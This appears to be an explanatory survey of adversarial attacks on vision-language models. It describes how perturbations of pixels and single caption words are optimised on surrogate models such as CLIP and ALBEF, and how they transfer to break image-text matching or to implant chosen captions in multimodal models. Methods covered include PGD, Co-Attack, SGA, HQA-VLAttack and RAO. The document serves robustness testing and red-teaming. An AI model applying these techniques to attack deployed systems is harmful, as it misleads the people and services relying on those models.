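# Adversarial stress tests of vision-language models before release

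## How vision-language models match images to text, and how small changes break the match

Vision-language models are neural networks that relate images to text. Given a photograph of a dog on a beach, such a model can pick the right caption from a thousand candidates, or find the photograph when someone types the caption. Newer models can also answer questions about the photograph. Adversarial stress tests measure how easily these abilities fail when a tester deliberately makes small changes to the image or text. Most of these tests disrupt the numerical match between an image and its description.

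### Two encoders and a measure of similarity

A vision-language pre-training (VLP) model learns from a very large number of images paired with text, mostly from the web. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million such pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns pixels into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Many image encoders are vision transformers, which first cut the picture into small squares. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The layers then pass information between the squares, and a last step combines the results into one vector.

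Cosine similarity compares the two vectors by scaling each to length 1, multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the products. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When an image and a text with the same content get similar vectors, researchers call this image-text alignment, which is unrelated to alignment with human values.

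Two untrained encoders have no reason to agree, and the contrastive loss is what brings them together. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. Of these $N^2$ combinations, $N$ are real pairs and $N^2-N$ are wrong ones. In the notation of *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the loss for the $i$-th image is

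$$\mathcal{L}_i^{I\to T} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^v, z_i^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^v, z_j^t)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i^v$ is the vector of the $i$-th image, $z_i^t$ the vector of its own caption, and $z_j^t$ the vector of the $j$-th caption in the batch, all scaled to length 1. The function sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the model separates close scores. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among all $N$. If that probability is 1, the loss is zero. A corresponding term for each caption compares it with all the images. The full loss is the average of all $2N$ terms, one for each image and one for each caption.

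The formula turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. At a temperature of 0.01, the right caption is about 148 times as probable as a wrong one if its similarity to the image is 0.05 higher.

### Models that also fuse the two streams

CLIP compares a summary of the whole image with a summary of the whole text. It never compares individual words with individual patches of the image, which limits it on tasks that depend on detail. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, added this step in their model ALBEF. A 12-layer image encoder and a 6-layer text encoder first work separately, and the contrastive loss aligns their outputs. Another 6-layer network, the fusion encoder, then uses cross-attention to relate each word to the image patches. Two more losses train this part. One trains the model to classify whether an image and a text belong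 together, favouring mismatched pairs in which the two seem most similar. The other trains it to predict hidden words, 15% of the text, from the image and the remaining words.

*Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that CLIP ranks candidate matches by cosine similarity alone. ALBEF uses similarity only to draw up a shortlist, which its fusion encoder then re-ranks. With ALBEF, an altered image can therefore fail either by missing the shortlist or by being ranked too low on it.

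TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF but more training objectives. In *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2022) observed that pulling images towards their captions does not ensure that similar images end up near each other. They added a contrastive loss between two randomly altered versions of the same image, another within text, and a third that links local regions to the summary of the whole.

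*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that runs in three modes, which share most of their parameters: as two separate encoders, as a fusion encoder that judges whether an image and a text match, and as a decoder that writes a caption. The group also used the model to clean its training data, because web captions often describe something other than what the picture shows. For example, BLIP replaced one photograph's caption, "from bridge near my house", with "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset".

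### From matching to answering

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. Usually, a vision encoder processes the image and passes its output to a language model. LLaVA, the system in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses the image encoder of a large CLIP model. A trainable matrix transforms the encoder's output, and the language model Vicuna processes the result as if it were a sequence of words. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes other designs that compress the visual features with learned queries or feed them into several layers of the language model.

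However the encoder is connected to the language model, the language model receives only the image information that the encoder passes on. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress this dependence in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They built 210 small MLLMs from 70 encoders and three language models, keeping every encoder frozen while they trained the rest. When a developer freezes an open encoder in this way, the finished product contains the same encoder that anyone can download and study. Other developers train the encoder along with the language model, so its parameters come to differ from those of the public version.

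CLIP remains a foundation of many of these systems, according to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026). Separate encoders are still common in current models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has one with 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses its dimensions as a template. Some models, such as Gemma 4 12B Unified, instead feed image patches straight into the language model, so a tester has no separate encoder to imitate. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found such models less efficient at every scale trained, but extrapolated that they would catch up at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, far below the training budgets of leading models.

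### Adversarial examples and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model errs, although a person would judge the input unchanged. The perturbation budget is the largest change that the rules of the test allow. For images the rule is usually

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the altered one, $\epsilon$ the budget, and the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference in any single colour value. An ordinary pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Take a pixel whose red value is 120. Under a budget of 2/255 it may end up anywhere from 118 to 122, a shift of less than 1% of the range. Under 16/255 it may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, a shift of about 6%, which can show as faint grain in a smooth area such as sky. The same freedom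 applies to green and blue, and to every other pixel.

For captions, the budget is the number of words that can be changed. In 2023, Lu and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 2/255 and one changed word, and Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same limits in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*. The word limit is more awkward because, as Shen and colleagues concede, readers notice a swapped word more easily than shifted pixels. A swap may also change the caption's meaning. If "black dog" becomes "white dog", for example, the model is correct to give a lower similarity.

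It may seem odd that a shift of 2 in 255 could matter at all. The reason is the number of values that can shift together. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and for small changes the similarity between image and caption moves by roughly

$$\sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change to the $j$-th value and $g_j$, the gradient, is how fast the similarity rises with that value. Someone who knows the gradients can pick the sign of every $\delta_j$ so that all the terms pull the same way, for a total drop of $\epsilon\sum_j |g_j|$. Random noise of the same size pushes up about as often as down, and most of it cancels. If all the gradients were equally large, the deliberate change would move the similarity about 388 times as far as typical noise, 388 being the square root of 150,528. Real gradients are uneven and the approximation gets worse as the changes grow, so that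 figure is an idealised one.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how much small changes to a photograph can raise its similarity to an unrelated caption. On one version of CLIP, unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 with unrelated captions. After changes of at most 8/255, the average rose to 0.570, higher than the 0.313 for pictures that an image generator had made from those same captions.

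### Access and aim

Computing gradients requires access to the model's parameters. An attack that uses this access is called white-box, and an attack without it is called black-box. When a company sells a model through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns answers, outsiders can only make black-box attacks.

A tester who lacks the target model's gradients can use a transfer attack. The tester computes the change on a surrogate model, an open model such as CLIP, and then gives the altered image to the target model, the one under test. The attack works only if the two models share a weakness, which is far from certain. Lu and colleagues altered only images, using a standard method and a budget of 2/255. Their attack, computed on ALBEF, succeeded in 52% of cases on ALBEF itself but in only 3% on TCL, even though the two models share an architecture. Later methods close much of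 this gap. Shen and colleagues altered both the image and the caption, and their attack succeeded in 75% of cases when transferred from ALBEF to TCL.

A query attack instead uses the target's own answers. The tester sends many slightly different versions of an image, records how the answers shift, and uses those shifts to estimate how to change the image next. Zhao and colleagues used 100 queries per estimate. A query attack can work where a transfer attack fails, but it takes time and money, and an operator may notice the traffic. The tester can build a transfer attack without feedback from the target, so the same images can be used to test many models.

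Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, such as no longer ranking the right caption first. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model makes the specific error the attacker chose. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the target text described a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche, and the captioning model BLIP-2 described an altered picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car. Targeted attacks are harder because nearly all possible errors differ from the chosen one.

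### How a stress test differs from other tests

An ordinary benchmark reports clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unchanged inputs. Tests on naturally degraded images add blur, fog, sensor noise or heavy compression, and measure average performance under conditions that were not chosen to fool the model. Such degradation can change pixels by much more than 16/255 and do little harm to performance. An adversarial stress test searches within a small budget for the change that harms performance most, and reports robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under a stated attack and budget.

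Good results on the first two kinds of test do not guarantee good results on the third. There is a hint of this in the results for TCL, which is trained to give randomly altered versions of an image similar representations. In Lu and colleagues' white-box tests, which altered only the images, the attack succeeded in 78% of cases on TCL and 52% on ALBEF. The two models also differ in other training objectives, so the comparison does not show which one caused the gap, but training on random changes did not protect TCL against deliberately chosen ones.

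### An early call for testing before release

Until 2023, attacks on VLP models were mostly white-box. Zhao and colleagues tested what an attacker without access to a model's internals could do to the larger models then starting to generate text about images. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and paired each with a random caption to implant. Using CLIP and BLIP as surrogates and a budget of 8/255, they tried two methods. One moved the photograph's vector towards the caption's vector, and the other moved it towards the vector of an image that Stable Diffusion had generated from the caption. They then asked each target model what the image contained and scored how closely the answer resembled the implanted caption. Unrelated sentences score around 0.4 on this scale.

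| Target model | Clean photograph | Transfer, aiming at the caption | Transfer, aiming at a generated picture | Generated picture, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

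The paper reports a high success rate for transfer. That seems fair for BLIP and UniDiffuser, though BLIP's figure may overstate transfer because BLIP was also a surrogate. The attack had little effect on LLaVA until the queries began, even though LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder. Aiming at the caption had produced by far the higher scores on the surrogates, but it did worse on all six targets. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this approach fitted the surrogate too closely.

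They also limited their claims to image files fed directly into a model, and left pictures taken by a robot's or a car's camera to later work. They recommended more broadly that developers should test a large multimodal model's worst-case performance before deploying it, through red teaming (organised attempts to make a system fail) or adversarial attacks. At the time, OpenAI was holding back GPT-4's image input over safety concerns. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA were already public, but nobody had thoroughly examined their worst-case behaviour.

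## How a transfer attack on image-text matching is built

Transfer attacks on image-text matching share a basic method. The tester defines a score that rises as the surrogate model's match between an image and its caption gets worse. The tester then makes small changes to the pixels, step by step, to raise the score, and replaces a word in the caption to raise it further. Since 2022, researchers have kept this method but changed the score, the search for pixel changes and the choice of word.

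### The objective

CLIP, ALBEF and TCL are the usual surrogates. One is enough, but a tester who has several can add up their scores, which takes more computation.

For an untargeted attack, the score in its full form is

$$J(\delta) = -\sum_{j\in P}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_T(t_j)\big) + \sum_{j\in N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_T(t_j)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ the change to its pixels. The surrogate's image encoder is $f_I$, its text encoder is $f_T$, and sim is cosine similarity. $P$ is the set of captions that describe the image, and $N$ is a set of captions from other images. The tester looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that maximizes $J$. The first sum pushes the image away from its true captions and the second pulls it towards wrong ones, which is the reverse of contrastive training.

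A targeted attack has a simpler score:

$$J_{\text{target}}(\delta) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, e^*\big)$$

The vector $e^*$ represents the content the tester wants the model to detect in the image. It can come from a caption or another picture, and Zhao and colleagues compared the two.

### Changing pixels, then words

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step computes the gradient of $J$ for every colour value, moves each value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises $J$, and trims whatever exceeds the budget:

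$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} J(\delta_k))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, plus or minus, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Lu and colleagues take ten steps of 0.5/255 under a budget of 2/255, and several later studies use the same settings. A red value of 120 can reach its limit of 122 in four steps. The other six steps are useful because the gradients change as the image changes, so a value that first went up may do more harm if it comes back down.

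Words cannot be changed in tiny steps the way pixels can, because nothing lies a fraction of the way from "dog" to "cat". The tester has to list possible replacements and try them. A common tool is BERT-Attack, which looks for the words that most affect the attacked model's output, then generates substitutes with BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Lu and colleagues allow ten candidates per word and keep the caption whose vector is least similar to the image's.

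The transfer requires no further search. The tester may have to resize the image, because in these experiments ALBEF and TCL take images at 384 by 384 pixels and CLIP takes them at 224 by 224. The target model then ranks a collection of captions for the altered image, or a collection of images for the altered caption. At rank 1, the strictest setting for the model, the attack succeeds if the top result is wrong.

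### A toy example

Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions, so that a single angle described each one. The image lies at 0 degrees, its true caption at 20 and a wrong caption at 60. The cosine similarities are 0.940 for the true caption and 0.500 for the wrong one, so the model ranks them correctly.

The tester finds a pixel change that turns the surrogate's image vector 45 degrees towards the wrong caption's vector. The image vector is now 25 degrees from the true caption's and 15 degrees from the wrong one's. The similarities become 0.906 and 0.966, so the wrong caption now ranks first.

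Now the tester gives the same pixels to the target. Assume that the target places both captions where the surrogate does, but that these pixels turn its image vector by only 15 degrees. The true caption is then 5 degrees away and the wrong one 45, with similarities of 0.996 and 0.707, so the attack fails. The true caption matches even better than before, because the image vector has moved towards it on the way to the wrong one. The ranking would have reversed only if the vector had turned more than 40 degrees, past the halfway point between the captions.

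A large turn can also fail if it goes in the wrong direction. If the tester uses only the first sum of $J$ and pushes the image away from its true caption, the shortest turn in this example is backwards, to −45 degrees. The similarity to the true caption drops from 0.940 to 0.423, but the similarity to the wrong caption also drops, to −0.259, so the true caption still ranks first. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and real collections have thousands of captions, so an image that moves away from one caption is more likely to land near another than it is here. The problem still occurs in practice, and researchers took several years to deal with it.

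### Co-Attack: making two changes work together

Altering both the image and the caption gives the tester two chances to break the match, but the changes can cancel out. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, give an example from visual entailment, a task in which the model decides whether an image supports a statement. A change to the image alone made ALBEF switch from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the attack failed when they added a separately computed change to the text. They then measured the angle between the directions in which the two changes pushed ALBEF's combined vector for image and text. It could be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, so some pairs of changes worked almost directly against each other.

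Their remedy, Co-Attack, changes the caption first, because a search over words is hard to steer, and then fits the image to the altered caption. For CLIP, the search over the image maximises

$$L\big(f_I(x'),\, f_I(x)\big) + \alpha_2\, L\big(f_I(x'),\, f_T(t')\big)$$

where $x'$ and $t'$ are the altered image and caption and $L$ measures how much two representations differ. The first term moves the image away from its original position. The second, with a weight of 3, moves it away from where the caption has gone. For ALBEF, a similar formula uses the output of the fusion encoder, and with it most of the angles fell below 90 degrees.

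Zhang and colleagues tested Co-Attack only on models whose gradients they had. Their main collection was Flickr30K, which has 31,783 photographs with five captions each. When CLIP was used to retrieve captions, Co-Attack succeeded in 74% of cases, compared with 64% when the image and text were changed separately. The benefit was less consistent on ALBEF, where success rose from 66% to 71% on Flickr30K but fell from 61% to 59% on MSCOCO, a larger collection.

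They also found that, for retrieval with ALBEF, attacking the outputs of the two separate encoders worked about as well as attacking the output of the fusion encoder. For entailment, which depends on the fused output, attacking that output raised the success rate from about 39% to more than 50%. Most later transfer methods target the separate encoders, which CLIP also has.

Coordinating the image and text changes made the attack stronger on the model it was built on, but slightly weaker when transferred to another model. When Lu and colleagues ran both versions on ALBEF, Co-Attack succeeded in 77% of cases and separate changes in 66%. When they tried the altered pairs on TCL, Co-Attack succeeded in only 15% of cases and separate changes in 18%.

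### Set-level Guidance Attack: more captions and more sizes

Lu and colleagues traced many of these failures to Co-Attack's use of one caption at a time, even though a photograph of, say, two men on a roof has several correct captions. In the supplement to their paper, they gave TCL the images that no longer matched any of their true captions on ALBEF, and 50.5% of them matched a caption that the attack had not used. On ALBEF, moving an image away from one caption had usually moved it away from the others too, but TCL arranges its captions differently.

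Their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore uses all the captions at once, about five per image, and several sizes of the picture. It has three stages:

1. Change one word in each caption so that the caption becomes as dissimilar as possible to the clean image.
2. Change the image so that it becomes dissimilar to all the altered captions, at five sizes from half to one and a half times the original.
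3. Go back to the original caption and choose its one-word change again, this time against the altered image.

The second stage maximises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{r\in R}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(g(x',r)),\, f_T(t_i')\big)$$

where $t_i'$ is the $i$-th of $M$ altered captions and $g(x',r)$ is the altered image resized by the factor $r$. The sizes guard against changes that depend on the exact pixel grid. A model should recognise a dog at half the size, so a change that confuses the surrogate at every size is less likely to exploit a quirk of one resolution.

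With SGA, the share of images that matched another true caption on TCL fell from 50.5% to 28.9%, and the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL rose from 15% to 45%. Reversing the order of the stages gave similar results, and an extra round raised the success rate slightly but doubled the computation.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether generic improvements from image classification could do as well. One was momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients over into each new step. It raised Co-Attack's transfer to TCL from 15% to 25% but lowered its success on ALBEF from 77% to 65%. This is good evidence that the extra captions and image sizes accounted for most of SGA's improvement. They helped much less when the target was CLIP, which has a different architecture. SGA reached 33% on CLIP, compared with 31% for changes computed separately.

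### HQA-VLAttack: bringing in the wrong captions

SGA's objective contains only true captions, so it can fail in the same way as the toy example at −45 degrees. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *HQA-VLAttack* by measuring average similarities after attacks with SGA and a successor, DRA, which also uses intermediate images from the course of the attack. Both methods lowered the similarity of matched pairs, as intended, but they also lowered that of mismatched pairs. The true caption can still rank first if all the scores fall together.

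HQA-VLAttack adds the wrong captions to the objective and maximises

$$\sum_{v\in \mathrm{Trans}(x')}\Big(-10\sum_{t\in T_p}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(v),f_T(t)\big)+\sum_{t\in T_n}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(v),f_T(t)\big)\Big)$$

$\mathrm{Trans}(x')$ is the set of resized copies of the altered image. $T_p$ contains its true captions in both their original and altered forms, and $T_n$ contains the altered captions of the other images in the same batch. The numbers of captions help to explain the weight of 10. If each of the 16 images in a batch has five captions, there are 75 wrong captions for every image and only ten versions of its own. With equal weights, the wrong captions would dominate the sum. Larger batches, which supply more wrong captions, made the attack stronger, but Liu and colleagues chose 16 to limit the computing resources needed.

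Before this stage, Liu and colleagues give the search a better starting point by pushing the image away from its original representation in every layer of the encoder. Earlier methods treated all layers alike. Liu and colleagues give more weight to layers whose summary of the image is closer to the final one, but avoid giving too much to the top layers, which differ most between models. When attacks built on ALBEF were tested on TCL, removing either image stage lowered the success rate.

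HQA-VLAttack also chooses replacement words differently. BERT picks words that fit the sentence, so it may replace "love" with "hate" in "I love you". HQA-VLAttack instead takes synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors, which are adjusted to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It tries every synonym at every position in the caption and keeps the version least similar to the image. It uses BERT only for words missing from the synonym list.

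A word counts as a synonym at a cosine similarity of 0.4, which is a generous threshold. Whatever the threshold, substitutions in this field need checking by eye. The supplement to another attack paper, *Transform to Transfer*, includes examples in which a baseball "catcher" becomes a "pitcher", a "pink" dress becomes "turquoise", and an "igloo" with people in front of it becomes an "octagon". These swaps alter the meaning, as does the change from "black dog" to "white dog".

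### RAO: past gradients and parts of the image

PGD follows the gradient at the current image and nothing else. Shen and colleagues suspected that such a search settles too early on changes that suit only the surrogate. Their method, Reorienting Adversarial Optimization (RAO), stores the gradients from all earlier steps and uses them to look in other directions. One step runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and add it to the store.
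2. Mix the stored gradients in ten random ways. Five mixtures use only positive weights. The other five can include negative weights, so they can point away from an earlier gradient.
3. Take a trial step along each mixture, and keep the trial images that score higher than the clean image.
4. Compute a fresh gradient at the current image and at each trial image still in play. Convert each gradient into an update of 0.5/255 per colour value, add up the updates and trim the result to the budget.

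The test in stage 3 is probably easy to pass. After a few steps the current image scores far above the clean one, so most trial images near it should too. If all ten pass, the eleven updates can add up to 5.5/255, enough to move a colour value from one end of the budget to the other in a single step. The updates also require eleven gradients where plain PGD computes one, so some of RAO's advantage may come from extra computation.

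RAO maximises a score of the same form as $J$ at the start of this section. The score includes the true captions in both their original and altered forms, and it drops the weight of 10. Instead of SGA's fixed set of sizes, RAO uses random crops, small shifts, noise and shrinking. These transformations seem to matter more than the search through past gradients that gives the method its name. Shen and colleagues tested this on the image attack, with CLIP as the surrogate and TCL as the target. When TCL searched for captions, removing the search through past gradients weakened the attack by about 2 percentage points, and then also removing the transformations weakened it by another 6.

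Shen and colleagues also prove that averaging over past steps reduces the expected interaction between pixel changes. Two changes interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and earlier work had linked weaker interactions to better transfer. The proof leaves out the selection of trial images, the adding up of updates from several places, the sign function and the trimming, so it supports the general idea of using past steps more than it explains the actual algorithm.

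For captions, RAO keeps the exhaustive search over synonyms and adds local image regions. It cuts five crops from the picture, one at each corner and one in the centre, each half as wide and half as high as the whole. It then picks the caption $t$ that maximises

$$-\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x), f_T(t)\big)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(r_k), f_T(t)\big)$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th crop. A hat that takes up 2% of a photograph can take up 8% of a crop, so a change to the word "hat" may register there when it hardly affects the similarity to the whole. When the attack altered only the caption, the crops added about 1.5 percentage points.

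### How Shen and colleagues tested RAO

The main experiment tests retrieval on Flickr30K, both from image to caption and from caption to image. The budgets are the usual 2/255 for the image and one word for the caption, and the attack's search runs for ten steps. Four models each serve as the surrogate: ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer as its image encoder and one with ResNet-101, an older convolutional network. Shen and colleagues test each surrogate's altered pairs on the other three models. This gives twelve combinations of surrogate and target and, with two retrieval directions, 24 transfer results for each method.

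RAO had the highest success rate in all 24, ahead of eight earlier methods that included Co-Attack, SGA and HQA-VLAttack. Its average ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the surrogate, and individual combinations varied even more. One pair of baseline figures looks like a copying error. Co-Attack has the same results, 28.59% and 40.34%, for transfer from the first CLIP to the second and from the second to the first, whereas Lu and colleagues reported different figures for the two directions. Correcting this would not change the ranking, because RAO leads by a wide margin there.

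Attack methods need to be compared at the same perturbation budget, because a looser budget can raise the success rate as much as a stronger method can. *Transform to Transfer* reports that SGA succeeds in 88% of cases from ALBEF to TCL at 8/255, nearly twice the 45% that Lu and colleagues found at 2/255.

Two further experiments reuse altered examples that Shen and colleagues made to attack retrieval on ALBEF. One tests a version of ALBEF adapted to locate the object that a phrase describes, and its average score fell from 57 to 42. The other tests BLIP on writing captions, and its score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 133 to 105. A rival method, SADCA, lowered scores slightly more than RAO did on two of the five caption measures. All the targets in these experiments are VLP models, so the results do not cover MLLMs.

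### One change for many images

The methods described so far compute a new change for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that a tester can add to any image, including images not used to make it. To find one, the tester raises the average score over a training collection. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) did this for images alone. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to generate both an image pattern and a replacement word. Its objective pulls each training image towards the captions in a random batch that lie farthest from it, so it resembles a targeted attack with a different target for each image. Reusing one pattern saves much computation, but the pattern cannot exploit the details of each image, and researchers often allow it a larger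 limit. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) uses 12/255, six times RAO's limit. Training with its recommended setting took about nine minutes on one graphics processor. The resulting pattern and word, computed on CLIP, succeeded in 41% of cases when ALBEF searched for captions.

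## Why an attack made on one model works on another

An altered picture may fool two models because many models have learned to rely on the same faint patterns, in which case a failure on one is a warning about the others. But the surrogate and the target may also just be closely related, for example because the target uses the surrogate's encoder. The failure is then weak evidence about models with other encoders.

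Some apparent transfer may come from captions that have become wrong rather than from a weakness in the model. RAO changes a word as well as the pixels, and the new word may make the caption inaccurate. When Shen and colleagues attacked TCL with changes made on CLIP, the pixel changes alone succeeded on 13.91% of image-to-text queries, the word changes alone on 20.13%, and the two together on 33.83%. It is hard to tell how much of the 33.83% reflects a fault in TCL without checking how many word swaps kept the caption's meaning.

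### Shared predictive features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks exploit patterns that really do help a model to classify images. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

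where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and their labels. In other words, $f$ tends to be high for one class and low for the other. The feature is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The shape of a dog's ears probably remains a useful cue when an image's pixels change slightly. A faint texture that often accompanies dogs may be useful too, but a shift of a few pixel values can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both cues, so two models that learn from similar data tend to pick up some of the same brittle features. A change that reverses one of these features will mislead both models.

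To test whether brittle features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class, altered the pixels slightly until a standard model chose that class, and used that class as the new label. To a person, the new collection just looked mislabelled. They then trained a new model on it and tested the model on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the classes at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%.

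The 43.7% result is stronger evidence because, under the fixed rule, a model that relied on visible content would call a real dog a cat and do worse than guessing. The useful information must therefore have come from the tiny alterations. With random labels, visible content can also contribute slightly to the result.

If shared features cause transfer, an architecture that learns more from these altered photographs should also be easier to fool with attacks made on the model used to alter them. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern across five architectures, using photographs altered to fool a ResNet-50. Five is a small sample, and an architecture that is good at picking up faint patterns in general might score high on both measures without resembling ResNet-50 in particular.

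Preetum Nakkiran deliberately built adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a model trained on them did not learn to classify well. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared features, but it also means that some adversarial examples exploit something else. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that were initially sceptical of the original finding went on to replicate and extend it. All of this work concerns image classifiers, so applying it to image-text matching is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

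### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approached the question through gradients. Suppose that the change is small enough for the target's loss, its measure of error, to rise in a straight line. Suppose also that the budget $\epsilon$ limits the overall length of the change, so that the best attack on the surrogate simply follows the surrogate's gradient $\hat g$. The target's loss then rises by

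$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the angle is zero and the rise is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. If the cosine is 0.2, the transferred attack keeps a fifth of that effect.

The formula gives two reasons an attack transfers. A target with steep gradients is easy to attack whichever surrogate is used, and an attack transfers better if the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the target's. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor: how much the surrogate's loss would change if someone retrained it on a fresh sample of similar data. If it would change a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of that one training run.

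"Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?" (Demontis et al., 2019) examines attacks built on one model, the surrogate, and used against another, the target. It found that transfer depended on how sensitive the target was to small input changes, how closely the two models' gradients aligned, and how much the surrogate's loss varied with its training data. The tests covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using classifiers much smaller than today's vision-language models. Simpler surrogates usually produced attacks that transferred better. In the digit tests, the surrogate and target were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, so transfer there did not depend on shared training examples.

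This account is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It describes what has to align between two models for an attack to transfer, and shared features are one reason the models might align in that way.

Attacks may also transfer because the target model inherited its encoder. If a multimodal model contains a frozen copy of the surrogate, the two have the same gradients up to the encoder's output. If this explanation is right, attacks should transfer well to models with the same encoder and much less well to others. A related encoder does not guarantee success, however. In the 2023 tests, transferred attacks hardly affected LLaVA, although it contains a CLIP encoder.

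### Why the direction matters

RAO's attacks transfer much better from ALBEF to CLIP than from CLIP to ALBEF. Shen and colleagues report that changes made on ALBEF succeeded against CLIP ViT-B/16, a version with a vision transformer, on 62.33% of image-to-text queries, compared with 32.01% in the other direction. For text-to-image queries, the figures were 69.88% and 49.91%. RAO itself is not the cause, because the eight older methods in the same comparison also show this asymmetry, succeeding 1.8 to 3.7 times as often from ALBEF to CLIP as in reverse on image-to-text queries.

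Similarity alone cannot explain why attacks transfer better from ALBEF to CLIP than from CLIP to ALBEF, because it is the same in both directions. The target's vulnerability may explain it better. RAO succeeded on more than 60% of image-to-text queries against each of the two CLIP models, whichever surrogate it used. Against ALBEF and TCL, it exceeded 60% only when one was the surrogate for the other, and with CLIP surrogates it succeeded on 25% to 34%. CLIP seems easier to fool in general, while ALBEF and TCL have something in common that helps attacks transfer between them.

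Steeper gradients in CLIP could explain the first part, but Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across different kinds of model. For retrieval, it would make more sense to compare each model's gradients with how far the correct caption outscores the next best one.

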